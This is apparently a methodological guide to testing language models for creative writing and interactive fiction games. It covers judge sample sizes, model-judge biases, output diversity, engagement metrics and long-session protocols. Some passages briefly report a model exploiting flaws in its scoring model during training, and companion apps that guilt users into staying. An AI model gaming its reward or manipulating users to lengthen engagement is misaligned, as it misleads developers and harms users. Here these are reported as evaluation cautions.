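If judges saw only the best of five outputs, their ratings would partly reflect the skill of whoever chose the output. A tool without a retry button shows users the first output, even when it is bad.

Longer texts tend to win comparisons, so length needs care. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from a Reddit writing forum by their number of upvotes, and the more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests cutting both texts to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. But a text cut off mid-sentence looks faulty, so it is safer to set a shared length limit and trim to full sentences. If one model normally stops much earlier than the other, matching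 lengths hides a difference that users will notice, so the tester should also compare some outputs at their natural lengths.

The wording of the question can change the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked general readers to compare AI and human imitations of famous authors. The readers favoured the AI text when asked which was better written, but split evenly when asked which better captured the author's style. To guard against careless judging, the researchers required readers to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the justifications.

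Ties matter because many choices are close. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, three editors had to pick a winner from each pair but could mark the choice as hard. One editor marked 22% of pairs as hard, and the other two marked 42% and 47%. A tester who allows ties should report how many occurred. For example, if 60% of comparisons are ties and one model wins 55% of the rest, it wins 22% of all comparisons and loses 18%, a difference few users would notice.

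### How many judgments

The number of judgments depends on how small a preference the test must detect. Suppose people prefer one model with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \delta$. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximate number of judgments, not counting ties:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and $1-\beta$, the power, is the chance of detecting one that does. The $z$ terms are quantiles of the normal distribution, 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk and 80% power. For a true preference of 55%, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the formula gives 785. Using the smaller variance of a 55–45 split is slightly more exact and gives 783.

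| True preference | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Halving the margin to be detected quadruples the number of decisive judgments needed. If a third of comparisons end in a tie, collecting 783 decisive judgments takes about 1,175 comparisons.

The kNN-LM test had 135 judgments, which gives 80% power only for preferences of about 62% or more. If people had truly preferred one system 55% of the time, the test would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. Even this is optimistic, because three editors judged the same 45 pairs and the formula assumes independent judgments. With $m$ judges per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between their verdicts, the effective number is

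$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The editors' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If we use kappa as a rough value for $\rho$, the 135 judgments provide about as much information as 101 independent ones, which raises the smallest detectable preference to 64%.

It is therefore better to collect judgments on new pairs than to add judges to the same pairs. At the editors' level of agreement, a test with three judges per pair would need about 350 pairs, or 1,050 judgments, to match 783 pairs with one judge each. Some overlap still helps to show how far judges agree. A few people judging hundreds of pairs each would give a precise measurement of only their own preferences. Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for this by grouping each reader's judgments together when calculating margins of error.

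Testers do better to calculate the number of judgments from the preference that would justify switching models than from a pilot's win rate. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin between the models. In his example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies that the full test needs about 731 for 90% power. But 50 judgments have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true win rate could be 50%, which leaves no preference to detect, or 65%, which needs only 117 judgments. The pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating the tie rate.

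An inconclusive result doesn't mean two models are equally good. Lee found that 6 of 34 heavily compared pairs on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, had win rates within 10 points of even. Detecting their median margin of 7 points with 90% power would take about 500 judgments. To claim that two models are roughly equal, the tester should set a range of win rates that counts as equal, such as 45% to 55%, and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside it. An even result from 783 independent judgments has an interval of 46.5% to 53.5%, so it would pass.

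### Expert and lay readers

The choice of judges can reverse the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The models were given a prompt with 20 sample passages. In a second condition, the researchers further trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 blind comparisons.

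The study reports odds ratios, such as 0.13 for the writers' judgments of the quality of prompted AI text. This sounds like an eightfold preference for human writing, but the ratio divides the AI text's odds of winning by the human text's odds in the same pairs, which squares the difference. Converted to win rates, the results are:

| AI text compared with human text | AI win rate, trained writers | AI win rate, general readers |
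|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Further-trained model, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Further-trained model, style | 74% | 80% |

The writers and general readers disagreed about prompted models, but both preferred the further-trained one, general readers by more. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the writers' change partly to further training, which removed the clichés common in the prompted text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used a similar design and compared the groups by majority vote. The gap between experts and lay readers on quality was 38.7 points for prompted text and 6.7 points after further training.

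Readers also disagreed within each group. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among general readers, so one general reader's choice barely predicted another's. A 57% win rate among such readers averages very different tastes, and a panel of five could easily give the opposite result. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that story preferences varied by reader type. One type, made up largely of lay readers, gave most weight to features such as readability and varied vocabulary.

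More recent models do well with general readers even without training on particular authors. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings from 115 people on 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale of 1 to 5, the AI stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored significantly higher on two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and those who read in Italian saw the human stories in an AI translation, which may have hidden some of the difference.

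A product for the general public should have judges from the general public. Testers can add a few experts for a writing tool aimed at professionals, or to find faults such as clichés that lay readers may tolerate at first. Testers should report the two groups' results separately, because a pooled result would describe neither group.

### Model judges

#### Agreement with people

LitBench shows how well model judges predict readers' choices. It has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, each pair answering the same prompt. Fein and colleagues took several steps to make upvotes a fairer sign of preference:

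- Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the winner had clearly more than the loser.
- The winner appeared later than the loser, so it hadn't gained votes simply by being online longer.
- They removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one.

An accuracy of 50% is chance. The judges saw every pair in both orders:

| Judge | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
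| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| Model trained on 43,827 other pairs | 78% |

The trained judge was a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the texts people prefer. A similar model trained to write out its reasoning before judging was less accurate, at 72%.

Accuracy on human stories didn't carry over to AI stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the workers' choices. This experiment is closer than LitBench to a comparison of two products, so a tester who relied on a 73% LitBench score would have been overconfident.

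Another benchmark gave lower figures even for human preferences. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models as judges on WritingPreferenceBench, and they averaged 53.9%, against 58.2% for reward models. Models that were better at reasoning weren't noticeably better judges. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), WritingPreferenceBench's creators chose pairs of texts with similar lengths and no factual or grammatical errors, and at least two of three professional evaluators had to agree on the winner. The remaining differences are in creativity, style and emotional effect, which judges have to assess mostly by taste.

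The models in these studies are one or more generations old, and newer ones may agree with people more often, but close comparisons will probably remain the hardest. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers to open-ended questions. Model judges, reward models and perplexity all tracked the average rating less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. A tester choosing between two good models mostly faces comparisons like these.

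An unreliable judge also makes every preference look smaller. Suppose people prefer model E in a share $p$ of pairs, and the judge agrees with them in a share $a$ of pairs, whichever model they prefer. The judge's share for E, $q$, is then given by

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If people prefer one model's outputs 55% of the time, a judge that is right 73% of the time will pick them about 52.3% of the time. Detecting the preference then takes about 3,700 comparisons, instead of the 783 needed with a judge that is always right. With a judge that is right 53.9% of the time, it takes about 129,000. Model judgments are cheap, so 3,700 may be practical, though they should cover many different prompts.

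#### Bias

Extra comparisons can't correct a judge that favours one model's style. Suppose people are evenly split between models E and F, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time when they prefer E but only 60% of the time when they prefer F. Its overall accuracy is a respectable 70%, but it picks E in 60% of pairs. Collecting more pairs would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong figure.

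Tutone and colleagues found a bias of this kind toward AI writing. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the same 200 stories without showing it the sources. It scored the AI stories higher than the human ones on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, fluency and four other qualities. None of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama model, so the bias extended beyond the judge's own writing. On the human stories, the rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The human averages came from only about two ratings per story, which would lower these correlations even for a good judge.

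Perplexity also correlated only weakly with human ratings. Tutone and colleagues calculated each story's perplexity with Llama 3 8B, and the strongest correlation was −0.23, with ratings of how well the story achieved its aim. People slightly preferred more predictable stories, but the relationship was too weak to use for choosing between individual texts.

Model judges have several other known biases:

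| Bias | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Judges stuck with the first text in both orders in 18.9% of English comparisons, and with the second in 2.2% | Run each pair in both orders |
| Length | GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer texts about 10 points more than people did | Match lengths |
| Own output | GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own texts too high, even after adjustment for length | Use a judge from another developer |
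| Source labels | Scores for the same text changed with the author's name attached to it | Remove names, including from file names |

The figures for position and length come from *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested model judges in several languages. Two of its small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer texts slightly less than people did, so testers have to measure length bias for the judge they use. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured how much judges favour their own output and found that Llama 3 8B instead scored its own texts too low. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested source labels and found that an Anthropic judge gave higher scores to texts labelled as a rival's, while a Google judge gave them lower scores.

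If a judge's choice flips when the two outputs swap places, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends counting a tie or sending the pair to a person. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts but not the amount of evidence. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, collected 4,960 predictions from LitBench's 2,480 pairs and averaged the accuracy over the two orders.

Before relying on a model judge, the tester should have two people judge the same 200 pairs of outputs from the actual candidates. The tester should then compare how often the judge agrees with a person and how often the two people agree with each other. If people agree with each other only 60% of the time, a judge that also agrees with them 60% of the time is about as good as another person. The tester should also calculate the judge's accuracy separately on the pairs each candidate won. If the two figures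 differ by more than chance would explain, the judge is biased towards one candidate, and people should make the final comparison.

### Sameness across samples

Like scores that grade outputs one at a time, a side-by-side test can't detect a model that gives everyone the same answer. If model G always returns the same charming opening for a prompt, and model H returns a different, slightly less charming one each time, G wins. Taking several samples per prompt doesn't change this if each judge sees only one from each model.

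The difference shows when users retry. If 60% of users like G's single opening, still only 60% like it after three attempts. If each of H's openings has an independent 50% chance of pleasing a user, about 88% of users like at least one of three. Even without retries, sameness matters if many users publish what the tool writes.

#### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues measured how often a model gives similar answers to the same request. They chose 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor, and had each model answer each one 50 times at top-p 0.9 and temperature 1. They then turned the answers into vectors and calculated the average similarity within each set of 50, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Across 25 models, the average was above 0.8 for 79% of the sets. Answers to different requests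 had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same motto word for word. Among all 25 models' answers to a request, the 50 most similar came from about eight different models. Switching to a second model might therefore add less variety than a tester expects. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

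Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and a tone. Using the original study's data, they found that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

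Jiang and colleagues had described the answers about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. The re-analysis also examined the metaphors in a new set of 750 answers from 15 recent models. It found that 80.5% mentioned a river, and the other metaphors were spread thinly over many ideas. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85% used a river, so two users who each received one of these answers would both get a river 72% of the time.

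Neither study shows whether models are more uniform than people, who have long compared time to a river too. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 leading models with human writers and found the models significantly less diverse. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. Since larger models usually have lower perplexity, choosing by perplexity within a family could favour the less varied model.

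#### Add a diversity measure

The test of sameness can use the same prompts as the side-by-side test. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes a workable method from NoveltyBench, in which a model writes 10 outputs per prompt and a classifier groups equivalent answers. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), two outputs are equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other. People labeled 1,100 pairs on this basis, and 1,000 of those pairs were used to train the classifier.

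For a short-output tool, the steps are:

1. Choose about 100 prompts and have each model write 10 outputs for each, with the settings the product will use.
2. Discard unusable outputs and sort the rest into groups by their main idea, much as GroupEval does. If a language model does the sorting, people should check a sample.
3. For each prompt, record the number of groups, the share of the largest group, and the effective number of ideas, $\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$, where $p_k$ is the share of outputs in group $k$.
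4. Do the same for 10 human texts per prompt, where they exist.
5. Compare the models prompt by prompt and report the result beside the win rate.

The effective number of ideas is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread. If 10 outputs fall into groups of seven, one, one and one, they contain four ideas, but the effective number is 2.6. Two groups of five have an effective number of 2. The first set has the higher effective number even though 70% of users get the same idea, so the report should also include the share of the largest group.

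Sorting answers by idea is more reliable than setting a similarity threshold, since different ideas often score above 0.7. The two methods can give very different results. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for instance by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, vector-based diversity rose sharply, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers were impossible to classify. Because wording can change the results this much, the test should include any instructions that the product adds to the user's prompt.

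Human texts for comparison are now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online writers and suspected that language models had written most submissions. Older archives avoid this problem. The Reddit forum behind LitBench often has several stories for the same prompt, and most of those in LitBench's training set date from 2014 to 2022. A tester can cut them to the length of the product's outputs and count their ideas in the same way.

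## Evaluate long interactive fiction sessions

A side-by-side test of short outputs covers one turn of a game that may last for hundreds. Over a long session, a well-written reply can still damage the story by contradicting an event from forty turns ago or ignoring what the player just did. Finding these faults requires whole sessions with an active player. Fifty replies from one session also provide much less evidence than fifty replies from fifty sessions, so the results need more careful analysis.

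### Faults that build up over a session

Bicking (2025), a programmer who has worked on similar games, met most of these faults in one playthrough of the first release of Hidden Door, a storytelling game in which a language model writes the plot around the player's choices. He played an etiquette tutor in the world of *The Wizard of Oz*. Throughout the opening chapter, the story moved his character back and forth between a car and a dusty road. Almost every action succeeded, including teaching etiquette to wildflowers. Little happened on the road, and later a full paragraph described his character paying a bridge toll, with coins that first appeared in the same sentence as the bridge. In another playthrough, he gave his character mismatched socks, and they kept turning up in the plot.

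Bicking traces much of this to a lack of grounding, meaning that nothing in the story's world is settled until the model writes it. For example, when a player finds a treasure chest and must either open it or check it for traps, it is still undetermined whether the chest has a trap, and the player's choice affects what the chest turns out to have contained. His review covers one game in August 2025, and he expected a better model and better prompts to fix many of the faults. But most of the replies he quotes are fluent, and a judge who saw only one of them would find little wrong with it.

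Five qualities need a session to test:

| Quality | Example of a fault | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The player's sister has a new name at turn 60 | Share of early facts that later replies get right |
| Consistency | The character is driving in one reply and on foot in the next | Contradictions per ten turns |
| Response to the player | Every action succeeds, or none changes anything | Share of actions with a fitting consequence |
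| Pacing | Ten turns pass on the same road | Turns between events that change the player's situation |
| Repetition | The same socks solve every problem | Phrases and plot devices that recur across replies |

Response to the player is the hardest of these to judge from a transcript, because a reader can't see what would have happened if the player had acted differently. A tester can make two copies of a session at some turn, enter a different action in each, and let both run for ten more turns. If readers can't match the two continuations to the two actions, the player's choices have little effect.

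### How AI Dungeon chooses its models

Latitude has used blind tests, A/B tests, player feedback and usage data to choose models for AI Dungeon. According to AI Dungeon's *AI Versions and Updates*, a new version of its Dragon model did 5 to 10% better than the existing one in blind tests in August 2023. Latitude had made the new version to reduce clichés and repetition, and early testing found less of both. The announcement doesn't include the number of comparisons or a definition of "better". If "better" meant that players preferred the new version 55% of the time, confirming that preference would take about 783 independent judgments.

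AI Dungeon's version number changes when Latitude alters the model, the training data, the default settings, the way the game builds prompts or the way it processes outputs. A blind test between two versions therefore compares whole systems. This is useful to a company choosing what to release, but it can't show which change helped.

Live tests also find faults, such as empty replies, that comparing good replies would not reveal. Latitude released two models, MythoMax and Mixtral, for early access in December 2023 and made them official four weeks later. By then, MythoMax was more than 50 times less likely to return an empty reply than at launch. AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* describes how the company ran A/B tests and collected feedback for several weeks before releasing the original Dragon, which was based on GPT-3. The public evidence was a single story, which the founder wrote stayed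 coherent for hundreds of actions, though he admitted that he might have cherry-picked it slightly.

Latitude's *What is “Improve the AI”?* describes an optional setting that occasionally asks a player to choose the best of several replies during play. These players know the story and judge replies in the context the game actually supplies. But each judgment concerns only a single reply, and the players who opt in may be unusually devoted.

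The game's Dynamic options, which switch between models at random, come closest to a test of whole sessions. According to AI Dungeon, Latitude picks the models based on engagement, feedback and retention, and runs many experiments with different mixes. Players don't know which models they are getting, so the models' reputations can't sway their judgment. Latitude switches models to reduce the repetition and loss of quality that come from using one model for a long time.

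### Conversation length and retention

Other companies have published more of their data. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters played by language models. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to choose among four candidate replies at each turn. A small model scored the candidates, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The researchers trained three versions of this scoring model on past chats, each to predict something different, and tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days. A fourth group had no scoring model. The table shows changes relative to that group; retention is the share of users who were active on day 30.

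| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Someone who chose by conversation length would have picked the first version, which had the worst retention of the three. Its retention was 12.6 points below the second's, about twice their combined margin of error. The retry rate fell by nearly the same amount in all three groups, so it couldn't have distinguished the versions. Star ratings would not have helped much either, because 84% of rated messages on the platform had the top score of four stars.

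Measuring retention takes many users and a long time. Irvine and colleagues used at least 10,000 users per group in their retention tests and still had a margin of error of about 4.5 points on each figure. They therefore screened most versions by conversation length over about 12 hours and tested only the promising ones for a month. The first two rows of the table show that this screening can reject a version that keeps people coming back.

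Response time also affects the results. When the researchers added one second of delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. A larger model that takes two seconds longer must therefore write well enough to lengthen conversations by about 6.5% just to offset the delay. A test of the writing alone should give both models the same delay, while a test of the product should keep each model's actual response time.

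Chai also has evidence for switching between models. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three chat models of 6 to 13 billion parameters by choosing one at random for each reply, so each model continued a conversation that the others had partly written. On day 20 of the test, GPT-3.5 had higher engagement than any of the small models alone, but the mixture had higher engagement and retention than GPT-3.5.

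A test of single replies could not have predicted this result. On a fixed set of prompts, a random mixture wins as often as its components do on average, so a mixture of three models that each lose to GPT-3.5 must also lose. Any gain from mixing must therefore have come over many turns. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to the three models' different strengths, but they didn't test this against other explanations, such as less repetition. They also report user groups of 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

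Meta's published tests show that engagement can contradict an automatic judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each release, Meta randomly assigned users to the new or the old version for a week, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active, and depth, the total engagement of users who were active at all.

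Of the eight versions Meta released to the public, all but version 12 improved engagement. A scoring model that Meta trained on preferences scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. A second scoring model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited flaws in the first scoring model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, especially if the two scoring models give conflicting results.

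### The objection that engagement isn't quality

People may keep using a product for reasons unrelated to good writing. In Meta's tests, letting characters generate pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Long conversations can also be a sign of dissatisfaction. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), on a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, mentions users who lengthen conversations by repeating a question in the hope of a more interesting answer.

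A company can also raise engagement at the user's expense. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines companion apps that respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something left unsaid. It argues that these replies may keep people talking without increasing their enjoyment, and it tests curiosity, guilt, anger and enjoyment as explanations. An interactive fiction game could do the same by ending every reply on a cliffhanger, which would lengthen sessions while making the stories worse.

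*SAGE* (2026) defends optimizing a mental-health chatbot for the share of users who return the next day, although the difference between use and benefit matters more there than in a game. The developers argue that software records retention automatically, while questionnaires burden users and miss those who drop out. They also can't measure long-term benefits if few people return. Among the chatbot's users, more engagement went with greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire, but this is weaker support than it looks, because people who feel better may be more willing to continue.

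The case for measuring engagement is stronger for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to be engaging, and that people who enjoy it come back. Returning on another day is a more deliberate choice than sending one more message, so retention deserves more weight than session length. But some players may return because of reminders rather than love of the story, so a tester should also ask players why they came back.

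*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, describes a platform that asks users to report their mood with an emoji every five minutes during a chat. A story game could ask "Are you enjoying this scene?" at a few fixed turns instead of waiting until the end. If engagement rises but the answers get worse, the tester should reject the new version.

### Writers and users as judges

Someone without thousands of users can still learn from a few people who have a stake in the story. Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, put a model into Storium, a website where small groups write stories together in turns. An author could request a suggested passage, change it freely and publish the result. The researchers then calculated how much of the suggestion survived:

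$$\text{USER} = \frac{\text{length of the generated text that the author kept}}{\text{length of all the generated text}}$$

A kept stretch counts only if it includes at least one word other than common ones such as "the". If an author keeps a ten-word phrase from a 40-word suggestion, the score is 25%. Authors also rated each suggestion from 1 to 5. Over three months, Akoury and colleagues collected about 200 ratings and 175 edited passages for each of two decoding rules, with the same version of GPT-2:

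| Measure | Top-k, k = 40 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Relevance to the story | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| Likability | 3.32 | 3.21 |
| Coherence | 3.41 | 2.96 |
| Fluency | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The model wrote fluently, but authors deleted most of its text. With top-k sampling, the share they kept correlated with relevance at 0.51 and with fluency at only 0.13. Nine of ten authors interviewed named relevance as the main thing to improve. The problem was probably limited context as well as limited skill, since the average story on the site had 19,000 tokens and the model could use only 1,024.

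Long sessions need judges who know the story, and outside judges were a poor substitute. When crowd workers saw the same context as the model, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.07 and 0.20 on all four qualities, and most hadn't read the context. When they saw only the generated text, agreement on fluency rose to between 0.33 and 0.46, but they could no longer judge relevance.

In an earlier stage of the same study, perplexity matched authors' ratings reasonably well. Akoury and colleagues compared four versions of the model that filled the context differently. The version with the lowest perplexity, 21.0, also had the best ratings on all four qualities. The match was looser among the other three, where the version with a perplexity of 22.4 scored lower on fluency and coherence than the one with 25.1. Each version had only 62 to 90 ratings, so the small differences may be due to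 chance.

Edits are an imperfect measure of quality. Authors kept 29.5% of the proper nouns in the suggestions but only 13.5% of other words, and many of those names were already in the story. In a game, a player who leaves a reply unchanged may be satisfied or may not care. Still, AI Dungeon's *About our Premium AI Models* recommends a later Dragon model partly because its replies need fewer retries and edits. Testers can count retries and edits from logs without asking players to do anything extra.

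*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* shows that the ranking of models can depend on whether people use them or only read their output. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four models for five tasks: conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. Their framework, HALIE, extends ordinary evaluation by measuring the process as well as the final output, asking users as well as outside judges, and recording enjoyment as well as quality.

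The strongest model usually stayed strongest when people used it, but there were clear exceptions. The smallest of three GPT-3 versions was the worst at answering the quiz questions on its own, yet people who used it did best on the nutrition questions. When writing metaphors, people edited the instruction-tuned GPT-3's output least, but they spent less time and made fewer requests with the base model.

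The study's conversations are closest to interactive fiction. In them, 189 people talked with the models about everyday situations for more than ten turns or 250 words. They rated the instruction-tuned GPT-3 higher than the base model on fluency, good sense, humanness and interest, but for both models, 91% of replies left people willing to talk again. The base model was more specific, with 92% of its replies specific to what the person had said, compared with 83% for the instruction-tuned model. Lee and colleagues suggest that this specificity made up for its other faults. When a user mentioned having a cat, the instruction-tuned model asked for the cat's name in all five sampled replies. These models are several generations old, but a player's wish to continue can still depend on something that a list of quality ratings underweights.

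### Tests of long conversations and games

Some benchmarks test many turns without human players. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarizing documents, into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, such as "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later pieces supply details, such as how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt. A second model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

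Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Splitting the instruction was not the cause, because models that received all the pieces in one list kept 95% of their original performance. For two of the models, the researchers also tried repeating the earlier pieces. These are the average scores on four tasks:

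| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Keeping plot notes in a story game's context is roughly the same as repetition, which here recovered less than half of the loss in three of the four cases. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to fill in missing details too early and then rely on their own mistaken answers, which is a form of exposure bias. Story games are prone to the same error because players reveal what they want a little at a time.

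Most of the decline came from lower reliability. Across ten runs of the same instruction, the score near the top of the range fell by only 16% compared with the single-turn test, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. With only one session per scenario, either of two equally good models could therefore look much better than the other. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points in conversations.

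Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the decline to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. Their method for closing this gap significantly reduced the decline across different models. If they are right, a tester should try better instructions, which might change the ranking, before rejecting a model for poor long sessions. Either way, the 39% figure doesn't predict the loss in a story, where many replies are acceptable and a player may enjoy an unexpected turn.

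Meta's tests of its characters are closer to role-play. Testers talked with a character and mildly challenged it, and a model judge counted replies that broke the character's description. The rate of such replies fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, it fell from about 27% in the first version to 16% in the last. A score for staying in character therefore depends heavily on how hard testers challenge the character and which characters they use.

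#### Playing a text game and running one

Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) tests how well models play 25 interactive fiction games from Infocom, a company that made text adventures in the 1980s. One game can take a person more than 30 hours to finish. The model types commands for up to 500 steps, once with the official hints and once without. Its score is the share of fixed checkpoints it reaches. The model can see the whole history, which can exceed 100,000 tokens.

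As the history grew, models often made mistakes about earlier events. Some acted as if they had picked up an item when they hadn't. In *Zork I*, a model misidentified the room where it had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to climb back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. Models also repeated old actions more often as the context got longer.

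Running a story requires different abilities from playing one. In an Infocom game, a program keeps track of every room and object, and human writers supplied the prose, puzzles and pace. The model only has to understand that world and issue short commands. A model that runs a game like AI Dungeon must invent the world, keep it consistent, write well and decide whether the player's actions succeed, with no fixed ending to work towards. A model could do well on *TextQuests* and still be a dull narrator. The memory failures also matter when a model narrates, because a narrator that forgets where the matchbook is will contradict a player who remembers.

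Dungeons & Dragons is somewhat closer, since its campaigns are long and its explicit rules give a tester something definite to check. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes a project in which models play the game to test how well they perform over long stretches and follow its rules. For a story game without rules, a tester can record a few facts, such as the player's injuries and possessions, and check each reply against them.

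### A protocol for whole sessions

The test should run the complete product, with its memory system, trimming rules and chosen settings. A tester can start with about ten story openings that reflect what players choose, and run each one several times with every model. Three kinds of player are useful:

| Player | What it does | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Enters the same list of actions for every model | Early turns, empty replies, loops, impossible actions |
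| Simulated | A language model that chooses each action from the story so far | Hundreds of long sessions, tests of memory |
| Human | Plays as a customer would, with retries and edits | Enjoyment, pacing, the final choice |

Scripted player actions give the fairest comparison, but they stop fitting as the stories diverge. "I open the cellar door" makes no sense if one model never wrote a cellar. After the first ten turns or so, a script should use actions that fit any story, such as asking the nearest character for help. It should also include some actions that ought to fail. Bicking had to try several absurd actions before Hidden Door refused one.

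#### Planted facts and checkpoints

In the first five turns, the player establishes about 12 facts that the story can use later. They should vary in kind, such as a name, the place where the player hid a lantern, a promise, and a character's death. Facts with many possible values work best, because a model that guesses which of two hands a character injured will be right half the time.

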